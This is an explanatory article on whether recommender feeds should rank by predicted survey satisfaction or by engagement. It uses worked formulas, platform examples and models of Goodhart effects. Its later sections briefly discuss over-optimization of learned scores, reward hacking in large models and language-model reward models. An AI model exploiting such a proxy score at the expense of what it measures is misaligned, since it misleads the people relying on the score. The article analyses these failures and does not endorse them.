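# Is predicted user satisfaction a better target for recommender systems than engagement?

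## How feeds are ranked by behavior and by predicted survey answers

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a much larger stock and ranks them. The items may be videos, posts, news articles or products. Examples include YouTube's home page, the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook's Reels feed of short videos. Recommendations lead to more viewing on YouTube than channel subscriptions or searches do.

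Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven of them. Engagement means what users do with an item, measured by clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Five of the seven platforms also asked users what they thought of individual items. A platform can train a model to predict these answers and use the predictions to help rank the feed. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether this gives users more of what is good for them or only a subtler substitute for it.

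### How a feed scores an item

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube ranks videos in stages. The system first selects a short list of candidates from all available videos. A model then predicts several things the user might do with each candidate. A ranking function combines those predictions into a single ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by that score, with some final adjustments for variety.

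*Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation that Meta updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions for short videos, all about the user's behavior. They include how long the user will watch, whether the user will finish the video or skip it, and how likely the user is to like it, hide it or ask for less of the same.

The simplest way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

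Each p is a prediction, such as the probability of a like, and each w is a weight that the platform chooses. X, for example, has published its weights. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in 2026, the model makes about sixty predictions for every post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234.

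If the model gives a holiday photograph a 10% chance of a like from a certain user, 1% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.01% of a report, the photograph scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.023, or about 0.10, on these four terms. A political taunt with a 4% chance of a like, 4% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.05% of a report scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.117, or about 0.12. It ranks above the photograph, although this user is less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not totals across all viewers, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is a misreading. X then adjusts the sum with further rules, such as multiplying the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it.

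Platforms often want the weights that most increase retention, meaning whether and how often users come back. They commonly measure it by the number of people active each day or month. Retention describes a user's relation to the whole platform, so it can't be added to a single video's score the way a predicted like can. Companies mainly use it as a goal and test whether changes to the ranking raise it. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the best weights are hard to find, because experiments require many large, long trials and estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by hidden differences between users.

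### Why clicks and watch time fell short

In 2021, Cristos Goodrow, then YouTube's vice-president of engineering in charge of recommendations, described how clicks had misled the company about which videos people wanted. In his example, a tennis fan searches for highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan keeps clicking on similar videos until some real footage turns up, and a system that counts clicks records every one of them as a success.

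A click is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Every ranking system needs proxies because no platform can directly observe what a video is worth to the person watching. A click on a match video is a fair sign of interest until the platform starts ranking by clicks. Then videos with misleading thumbnails collect at the top of the feed, uploaders have a reason to make more of them, and clicks become a weaker sign of interest. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which optimizing a proxy weakens or even reverses its link to the goal. The term covers several distinct mechanisms, but this general definition is enough to understand what YouTube did next.

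In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking. Views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value. Watch time works well in the Wimbledon case because the fan watches twenty minutes of highlights but only a few seconds of commentary recorded in someone's bedroom.

Watch time also had faults. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. In a September 2026 interview covered in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described a viewer who stays to the end waiting for a payoff that never comes. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that some of YouTube's own staff, as well as outsiders, blamed the emphasis on watch time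 for favoring outrageous and offensive videos.

The largest data set showing that time spent is an imperfect measure of satisfaction comes from Google. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than two million interactions for which users had also rated the item from one to five. It compared the ratings with the completion ratio, the share of an item that the user got through. Higher ratings went with higher typical completion, but people who got equally far through an item often gave it very different ratings. Completion therefore reflects satisfaction in part but misses a good deal of it, which surveys are supposed to capture.

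### The survey route

The platform first runs an item-level survey, in which it asks a sample of users about one item they have just seen. Each answer is the user's stated satisfaction. Christakopoulou and colleagues write that every user at Google is equally likely to get the survey, which covers one item sampled from the user's recent history. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen once the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The user can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

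Very few users answer satisfaction surveys. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou attaches a survey question to about 0.5% of views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of those, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Google's response rate is also around 2%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small group of very active users produces most of the likes and comments on a platform, so random surveys give other users a better chance of being counted.

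Engineers then train a satisfaction model to fill in the missing survey answers. The model learns from completed surveys, with facts about the user, the item and the occasion as inputs, to estimate what any user would say about any item. This estimate is the user's predicted satisfaction. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes Facebook's version as a light extra layer on top of the main ranking model. The layer's inputs include the main model's predictions of likes, watch time and so on, so predicted satisfaction on Facebook depends in part on predicted engagement.

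The best-known use of predicted survey answers is YouTube's "valued watch time." YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks those who give a low or high rating why. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as valued. Since most viewers never fill in a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict the answer for everyone. The company checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

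Platforms feed predicted satisfaction into the ranking in different ways. Meta adds it as one more input to the final formula, where a high prediction gives a video a "modest boost" and a low one pushes it down. At Google, Christakopoulou and colleagues mixed it with engagement into a reward, the quantity that a recommender learns to maximize during training. Wu and colleagues replaced YouTube's hand-built formula with a learned one:

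score = p(click) / [p(click) + p(leave)] × lift

The fraction compares the chance that the user clicks on the video with the chance that the user abandons the page. The lift is the extra reward the system expects from now on if the user clicks rather than leaves. The main reward is the user's satisfaction with what they watch. Wu and colleagues call their goal long-term satisfaction. They calculate it as a running total of satisfaction with individual watches, giving later ones somewhat less weight, and don't include users' retrospective judgments.

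### From lasting benefit to the ranking score

Between what a video does for a person and its place in the feed there is a chain of five links:

1. lasting benefit, meaning how much the item is worth to the user on informed reflection and over time;
2. the user's judgment in the moment;
3. the answer the user gives to the survey;
4. the answer the model predicts;
5. the ranking score.

Each link is a proxy for the one before it, and something can go wrong at every join.

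Platforms do not measure lasting benefit, so their data will not show when it differs from a viewer's judgment in the moment. A person can enjoy a video that wastes the evening, or dislike a lecture that proves useful a year later. YouTube does not fully trust satisfaction for one class of content. Some viewers may say they are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company does not want to recommend them, so it uses separate classifiers, trained on the judgments of human evaluators, to rank them lower.

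The answer may also misreport the judgment. Answers depend heavily on wording, and participants in the workshop had seen clear differences between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". They also found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale, so the ratings barely separate good items from excellent ones. Facebook asks how well a video matches the user's interests, yet Meta describes the model's output as the probability that the user is satisfied, and a video can match someone's interests and still be bad. Some answers have little to do with the item. Bergen and Shaw describe fans who praise whatever a star uploads and hostile viewers who coordinate negative responses. A person's standards can also shift over the months, so that they rate the same quality differently.

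Kuaishou's researchers checked the survey answers against behavior and found that satisfied users also watched and interacted more than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check relies on the same signals that Li and colleagues call noisy and biased.

One statistical problem in predicting survey answers is that the people who respond are not typical. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, an earlier Google study by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, found that response rates rose with the rating, so satisfied users were overrepresented in the training data. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each answer by the inverse of the estimated chance of getting it. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding then counts twice as much as one from someone with a 2% chance. They had to cap the weights to keep training stable, which leaves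 some of the bias in place.

The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Meta's figures look better, although more than a third of the videos its model identified as a good match were not, according to users' own answers. Rough predictions can still improve a feed on average, since small advantages add up over many items. YouTube holds back some survey answers to monitor prediction error, but this check cannot reveal faults in the survey itself, because the held-back answers would share them.

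Predicted satisfaction is only one part of the ranking score. If its weight is small, even a good prediction will change the feed very little. Outsiders can seldom tell how large the weight is. Beaupré says that at YouTube the weighting varies from person to person, and from one moment to another for the same person.

Ranking by engagement also measures lasting benefit indirectly, by treating behavior as a sign of benefit, predicting that behavior, and using the prediction to compute a score. Ranking by survey answers replaces the behavior with the user's judgment and the answer they give. The system must still weight a prediction of that answer, and it has far less data from which to make the prediction.

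### Three videos in three different orders

An example with invented numbers shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the choice of proxy. A platform has three videos to offer one user. The first is a compilation of unsolved mysteries that keeps postponing its answers, the second covers a feud between two celebrities, and the third teaches how to use a kitchen knife.

| Video | Predicted minutes watched | Predicted stars | Chance of four or five stars | Chance of regret a week later |
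|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery compilation | 22 | 2.9 | 20% | 60% |
| Celebrity feud | 8 | 4.6 | 90% | 35% |
| Knife lesson | 6 | 4.1 | 80% | 5% |

The order is compilation, feud, lesson by watch time, and feud, lesson, compilation by predicted stars. A measure like valued watch time, which multiplies the minutes by the chance of a high rating, gives the same order as the stars, with 7.2 valued minutes for the feud, 4.8 for the lesson and 4.4 for the compilation. The order from least to most regretted later is lesson, feud, compilation. Regret is only one sign of lasting benefit and is also self-reported, but people report it after some reflection.

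The survey helps here by moving the compilation from the top to the bottom, but it does not put the lesson first. If the platform instead adds the two predictions together, as minutes plus a weight times stars, a weight of 5 gives scores of 36.5 for the compilation, 31 for the feud and 26.5 for the lesson, which is the same order as ranking by watch time. The feud takes the lead once the weight passes about 8, and the lesson overtakes the compilation at about 13. No positive weight puts the lesson above the feud, because the feud is ahead on both minutes and stars. To get the order that the user would endorse a week later, the platform would need other information.

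### The question and three positions

People disagree about whether predicted satisfaction is a better target for recommender systems than engagement. One position is that it is better, because people's survey answers contain information about value that their behavior does not, and a feed that uses this information serves them better even if the prediction is rough. Another is that any learned model of satisfaction will fail under strong optimization, because a system that searches hard enough for high predicted ratings will find items that the model overrates. A third is that satisfaction is the wrong target even when a platform measures it perfectly, because what people approve of in the moment can differ from what is good for them.

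The last two objections concern different gaps. Better surveys and larger models might narrow the gap between a user's survey answer and the prediction of it, but they would not affect the gap between the user's judgment in the moment and lasting benefit. Neither objection strictly contradicts the first position, because a target can be better than engagement at the weight a platform gives it today and still fail at a much larger weight.

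## The case that predicted satisfaction is a better target than engagement

The argument for predicted satisfaction requires only that it be a better target than engagement. Survey answers can be vague, flattering or careless and still improve a feed, as long as they track lasting benefit more closely than clicks and watch time do, and are wrong about different items. A survey that lets through one bad video in three would be a poor test of quality, but it would still be better than a click count that lets through two in three.

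Predicted satisfaction may be a better target partly because the platform decides what a survey measures. Engagement data record only the actions an app allows, whereas a survey can cover almost anything, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* points out in its account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether particular posts are "worth your time."

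Another reason is that answering a question usually takes more thought than tapping on the next video. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn this idea into a formal assumption. They give each item two values for each user: enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. Choices and ratings both depend on a mixture of the two:

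choice score = a × enrichment + (1 − a) × temptation

rating score = b × enrichment + (1 − b) × temptation

The argument assumes that enrichment has more weight in users' ratings (b) than in their choices (a). Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a prank video has 3 and 9. If a is 0.25 and b is 0.75, which are typical values in the paper's simulations, the user picks the prank video by 7.5 to 3.5 but rates the documentary higher, by 6.5 to 4.5. Only the ratings put the two items in the right order, although half of the prank video's rating still comes from temptation. Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption on psychological grounds but do not measure a and b, so the case also needs evidence from platform tests and audits of real feeds.

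### How consumption can rise while utility falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that wants only to make its users happy can still misread their behavior. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

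Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a stream of items, and four quantities determine how the visit turns out:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts;
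- W, the value of spending the same time on something else;
- q, the "span," which is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more;
- p, the "moreishness," which is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested and gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, any further item is worth nothing to it and costs W in lost time. The user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, and this takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two phases together gives:

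items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can estimate its total utility in advance and stays away if that total is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually moves toward more moreish items.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
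| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe how many items the user consumes but not the utility the user gets from them. As items become harder to stop consuming, visits double in length while the user's gain falls from 5 to zero. Engagement peaks at that point, and if the items become slightly harder to stop consuming, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to the heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

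The platform could also double the length of visits by finding items that hold the reflective self's interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at 0.9, the user again goes through ten items per visit but gains 10 from them. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from it whether it has helped the user or trapped them.

Moreish items are often more enjoyable too, so suppose that enjoyment v rises from 2 toward 3 as moreishness p increases. The user's utility then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and afterwards falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9. Visits get longer throughout, from 5 items to 6.2 where utility peaks and 14.5 where it reaches zero. A platform that maximizes engagement would therefore raise p beyond the level that is best for the user.

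How much harm this does depends on the available content. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to junk food, which is very moreish (it makes people want more) but has little nutritional value, and some to salad. They prove that when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement leaves users nearly as well off as possible. When the most engaging content isn't the content with the most utility, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest longer while giving less per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough.

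### What a few survey answers can reveal

A platform can use surveys to find out which kind of content it has. The simplest method is to check whether past feed changes that raised engagement also raised survey scores. If they lowered the scores, the content is closer to junk food.

A platform can also ask people at the end of a visit how happy they are with the time they spent, and compare the answers across short and long visits. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls with visit length if p is larger than q, and eventually rises if q is larger than p. Satisfaction that climbs at first and then drops suggests valuable but moreish content. The platform can instead ask how long people wanted to stay. If they wanted five items and went through eight, the three extra items imply a moreishness of 0.75.

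All these methods use averages, so they need far fewer answers than predicting each user's opinion of each video. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, a billion views would yield fewer than 100,000 answers. That is very little information about any one person's taste, but plenty to find out whether long visits leave people less satisfied than short ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend surveys mainly for deciding how far to trust engagement, rather than as the quantity to optimize. This is weaker support for predicted satisfaction than it first appears. The last few items of an overlong visit are worthless to the reflective self because it has already seen enough, though the same items might have been excellent an hour earlier. A survey question about one item can miss this, particularly if the user judges the item without considering the time already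 spent. The model also assumes that the reflective self answers the survey.

### Losses without any inner conflict

Engagement can be a poor guide even for users who always choose what is best for them, because it measures whether a person picked something, not how much they got out of it. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study how much this harms users in a model with popular and niche items. On each visit, the platform recommends two items, and the user takes the better one or does something else.

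In one model, a popular item is worth 1 on average to every user, and doing something else is worth 0. A niche item might be worth an average of 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to the rest, with values varying randomly from item to item. If fans of the niche are rare enough, a system that maximizes engagement will never show it. Users shown two popular items already choose one of them 84% of the time, so finding a fan can raise that user's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, while showing niche items to everyone else lowers engagement. But showing niche items to a fan would greatly increase that fan's utility.

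Besbes and colleagues propose first showing one popular and one niche item, then switching to two popular items if the user's choices suggest that they are not a fan of niche items. When the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before it, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. If the platform values only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

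These gains are so large because they come from an extreme case, in which fans are extremely rare and correspondingly enthusiastic. Simulations with a smoother spread of tastes gave similar results when few users liked the niche items. But the better policy learns entirely from users' choices, without surveys, so the model is good evidence that maximizing engagement can waste a lot of value and much weaker evidence that surveys are the remedy. A five-star scale would also struggle to capture tastes this intense, because users couldn't rate anything above five.

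### Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

Platforms have a huge amount of data on ambiguous user behavior and a little evidence that they trust more. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use the trusted evidence to interpret the ambiguous data. They applied their method to three days of Twitter notification data.

The method treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact: the user either values a notification or does not. One behavior, called the anchor, has a known relation to this fact. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They also needed three assumptions about the button:

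1. pressing it carries information about value, whatever else the user has done;
2. pressing it does not influence any of the other behaviors;
3. a press is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first.

The researchers then had to estimate how people treat notifications they do value. They compared random notifications, which they assumed had no value, with ones Twitter's algorithm picked, half of which they assumed had value. If users opened 2% of the random notifications and 6% of the algorithm's, for instance, they must have opened 10% of the valuable ones, since the average of 2% and 10% is 6%. With these estimates and the anchor, the method can calculate how likely a user is to value a notification given everything the user did with it.

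A click raised the probability of value from 50% to 65%, watching a video to 77%, following a link to 84% and replying to 93%. The method also accounted for combinations of behaviors, which a ranking formula with one fixed weight for each behavior cannot do. A long stay in the app meant a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if the user had clicked on it while already in the app.

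The results depend heavily on modeling the relations between behaviors correctly. People tend to open a notification before they press "See less often," and when Milli and colleagues left this out, the estimate for a click fell from 65% to 32%, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. They judged the final version by whether its probabilities were in a plausible order, and did not test whether ranking by inferred value made users better off.

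A survey answer could replace a button as the anchor. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's favorites as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, an ambiguity that a direct question about value avoids. They suggest using survey answers to check the inferred values. In either role, a few answers make a large amount of behavioral data more informative, so their scarcity is less of an obstacle than it seems.

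### Why two imperfect proxies can beat one

Suppose that two proxies, watch time and predicted satisfaction, each equal an item's lasting benefit plus an error that is zero on average. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the average squared error, and suppose this is 1 for both. If the errors are independent, one will often be too high when the other is too low, and the average of the two proxies has a squared error of:

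(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5

The average is twice as accurate as either proxy alone. The proxies don't have to be equally good, either. Predictions of survey answers are rough, so suppose that their squared error is 4. A plain average would now be worse than watch time alone, because its squared error is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. But if the platform puts a weight of 0.8 on watch time and 0.2 on predicted satisfaction, the squared error is:

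0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8

Adding a proxy four times as inaccurate as watch time has removed a fifth of the error. A weak prediction can therefore still be worth including in the ranking, but the benefit depends on how heavily it is weighted.

The benefit shrinks if the errors are correlated. With two equally accurate proxies and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the average has a squared error of 0.9, hardly better than one proxy. With a correlation of 1, there is no gain. In the unequal case, predicted satisfaction becomes useless at a correlation of 0.5, because its error then contains all of watch time's error plus some of its own.

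Whether the two proxies share an error depends on its cause. In the three-video example, the survey corrects the error in watch time for the mystery compilation, but the celebrity feud scores too high on both proxies, so no average of the two will correct its score. A system's design can also create shared errors. Facebook's satisfaction model relies partly on predicted engagement, so it can reproduce errors in those predictions even where users' actual answers would have corrected them.

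### Netflix and the objection from aspiration

The main objection to surveys is that people describe the person they would like to be. Netflix appeared to have found this when it replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up or down in 2017. Todd Yellin, then its vice-president of product, imagined a viewer who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler comedy, but watches the comedy ten times as often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes him as saying, "What you do versus what you say you like are different things." The Washington Times (2017) reported that Netflix's analysts had found little correlation between how people rated titles and what they watched, and that Yellin considered behavior the more important signal.

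If people's ratings reflect their aspirations, a feed based on those ratings will recommend too many worthy titles they don't watch. According to Quartz's *Netflix doesn’t care whether you think the film is good*, this had already led to bad recommendations, because some subscribers rated movies highly but mostly watched sitcoms.

However, Netflix kept asking members for their opinions, using thumbs instead of stars. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members misunderstood what the stars were for. People use stars on shopping and review sites to tell others how good something is, so members rated quality when Netflix wanted to know what they enjoyed. Quartz gave the example of someone who gives *The Crown* five stars for its production although the show is not to their taste. Thumbs made the purpose clearer, and members gave three times as many ratings in tests. Netflix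 also found that thumbs matched people's viewing more closely than stars had.

That last finding is less helpful than it sounds, because it uses viewing as the standard for judging ratings. If people often watch things they don't value, their answers to a good survey should differ from what they watch. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a viewer who gives a comedy three stars and keeps watching comedies may have an impulsive self that likes them more than the reflective self does. Or the viewer may enjoy comedies but be too snobbish to admit it. Ratings and viewing figures alone can't show which explanation is right. It would help to ask the viewer a week later which evenings they were glad to have spent watching comedies, and to see which subscribers stay.

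The objection also applies less strongly to item-level surveys than to Netflix's stars. Users answer the surveys in private and soon after watching, so aspiration is less likely to influence their answers than it is to influence a star rating, which looks public and may be for a film they never finish. Aspiration can still affect survey answers, but careful wording can reduce the effect.

Netflix later moved toward predicting approval. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes rewards that combine several kinds of feedback, such as whether a member plays a title, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. Many members never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Netflix can train a model to predict the missing feedback from their behavior so far. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions still rest on observed behavior.

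### When behavior is the better evidence

Behavior is better evidence than predicted satisfaction of whether someone will watch something at all. A researcher who worked on *Recommendation and Temptation* once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Recommending the film on an ordinary evening would probably have achieved nothing, however good it is.

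Anwar and colleagues show in simulations that ranking by clicks can be better for users than ranking by their ratings when the platform's items are more enriching and less tempting than what people would otherwise do. They give the example of a user who would otherwise gamble online. An informational video about language models might earn a high rating but would not keep this user from gambling, whereas a cat video might. The ranking that did best used estimates of both how likely the user was to choose an item and how much they would gain from it compared with what they would otherwise do. It recommended something like a popular science program, which was tempting enough to compete with gambling and also worth watching.

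Behavior is also the better guide when surveys show that the content is like salad. Engagement data are then plentiful and reasonably trustworthy, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the platform use them fully. Rough predictions of survey answers would add little and could make the ranking worse if weighted too heavily.

Watching the next video may be an impulse, but in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Longer visits from a shrinking number of users are therefore a warning sign that a platform can detect without a survey. However, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes return visits as sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation. A survey answer concerns one item and arrives within minutes, so a platform can use it to rank that item even when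 return visits would be a more trustworthy measure of whether the feed benefits people.

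## The case that any learned satisfaction model fails under strong optimization

A satisfaction model overrates some items and underrates others. Over everything it scores, these errors may cancel out, but a feed does not show users a random selection. The argument that any such model fails under strong optimization has three steps:

1. The model's predictions contain errors.
2. The ranker puts the items with the highest predictions at the top.
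3. An item can get a very high prediction by being very good or by being overrated, so overrated items gather at the top.

The effect grows with optimization pressure, which is how strongly a system selects or shapes content for a high score. Picking the highest-scoring video from a million applies much more pressure than picking it from ten.

Statisticians call the third step the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimization can exploit a model's remaining errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) concluded that accuracy, calibration and tests on held-out data do not rule out illusory gains in model-based estimates. YouTube's check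 of its predictions against held-back survey answers is therefore less reassuring about the top of the feed than about videos in general.

The three steps show only that the top items will be worse than predicted. That failure is mild, because the feed may still get better with every increase in optimization pressure. It is more serious if the feed stops improving, or gets worse while its scores keep rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses declining quality alongside rising scores as its working sign of over-optimization. In the worst case, users would be better off if the platform ignored the model.

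### Four ways a score and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

The regressional type comes from noise. Suppose a new video has three survey answers, all from viewers who happened to be in a good mood. The model overrates it, and a ranker that looks for high scores will find many videos with similar luck. If the score equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average:

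true value above the mean = score above the mean × V / (V + N)

If true value and noise have equal variance, a video that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, worth only 1 point above it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure, but higher scores still tend to mean better videos. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest type of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can shrink each score toward the mean by the right amount. Shrinking changes the order of the feed only when some scores are noisier than others.

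In the extremal type, selection reaches items for which the usual relation between score and value no longer holds. For example, if viewers in the survey data gave more stars to presenters who spoke to them more warmly, the model may predict the highest satisfaction for a presenter who gushes without pause, although nobody in the data rated such a video. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a system toward outputs that the training data barely cover. The measuring instrument can also have a limited range, as a five-star scale does. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed.

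The causal type occurs when a platform changes something that correlates with satisfaction but doesn't cause it. People follow channels whose videos they like, so a satisfaction model will learn that following a channel predicts high ratings. If the platform then prompts everyone to follow more channels, predicted satisfaction rises even though the videos are the same.

In the adversarial type, other people exploit the score to pursue their own goals. For example, a creator who knew that Kuaishou's survey question can appear after seven seconds could put the best joke in the sixth second to get better answers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British authorities paid a reward for dead ones.

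### Ten flattering videos among a thousand

A small example shows how the same score can help at one level of pressure and do harm at another. A platform has 1,000 videos. Each has a benefit b, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten of the videos also flatter the viewer, for instance by telling people that their failures are always someone else's fault. For these ten f is 5, and for the rest it is 0. Flattery raises the rating but lowers the true value:

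rating = b + f

true value = b − 0.5f

The platform keeps some share of the videos with the highest ratings and shows users a random choice from among them.

| Share kept | Flattering videos among them | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Top 50% | 10 of 500 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 10 of 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Top 5% | 10 of 50 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
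| Top 2% | 10 of 20 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Top 1% | 10 of 10 | 5.0 | −2.5 |

Ranking by rating works well up to a point. In the top 10%, the ninety ordinary videos have an average true value of 1.8 and easily outweigh the ten flattering ones, which average −2.5. Beyond that, the platform discards ordinary videos and keeps the flattering ones, until nothing else is left. (In about a third of random draws, at least one outstanding ordinary video gets into the top ten, so the average over many draws is about −2.1.)

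The rating would pass most tests, because its correlation with true value across all 1,000 videos is about 0.76 and a random sample of 100 videos would contain only one flattering video on average. The damage also depends on how creators respond. If they make 100 flattering videos instead of ten, keeping the top 10% yields about −2.4 instead of 1.4, so a level of selection that was safe when the platform introduced the rating would no longer be safe.

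The extra five points could arise because the model wrongly predicts that viewers like flattery, or because viewers really do give flattering videos high ratings. These two causes need different remedies, even though the arithmetic is the same.

### What a score leaves out

The example of the flattering videos assumes that they are bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason why high scores can go with low value. When the score omits something people care about, the system sacrifices it to gain more of what the score includes.

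One of their examples is a content recommender with four goals: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four goals' values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the squares of those values cannot exceed 100. Suppose the platform begins with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The total value is 16, and the sum of the squares is already at its limit (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100).

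If the platform maximizes only revenue and quality, these first rise to 5 each while diversity and well-being fall to 5 each, and the total reaches its maximum of 20. But the score can still rise, so the platform continues until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete score will eventually push total value below any level one cares to name. The main conditions are:

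- at least one thing of value has no effect on the score;
- the goals compete, so that raising one indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely;
- past some point, the gains are no longer worth the losses;
- the neglected goal can fall far enough;
- the system keeps optimizing until it approaches the highest possible score.

When these conditions hold, the result does not depend on the optimization method. Predicted satisfaction meets the first condition only partly. A viewer who is tired of similar videos may give the fifth one a lower rating, so ratings contain some information about variety. They contain much less about effects on other people or effects that the viewer notices only months later. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

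Small mistakes about value can matter more when a system plans ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a score gives a small reward for an intermediate step toward a goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but a long unrewarded stretch follows, so a system that maximizes its average reward stays at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a recommender that maximizes a running total of satisfaction could keep serving cooking lessons to a user who enjoys them, while the user never cooks.

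### The curves for reward models

The best measurements of over-optimization come from language models. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. A reward model closely resembles a satisfaction model, since both learn to predict people's approval from a limited set of their judgments.

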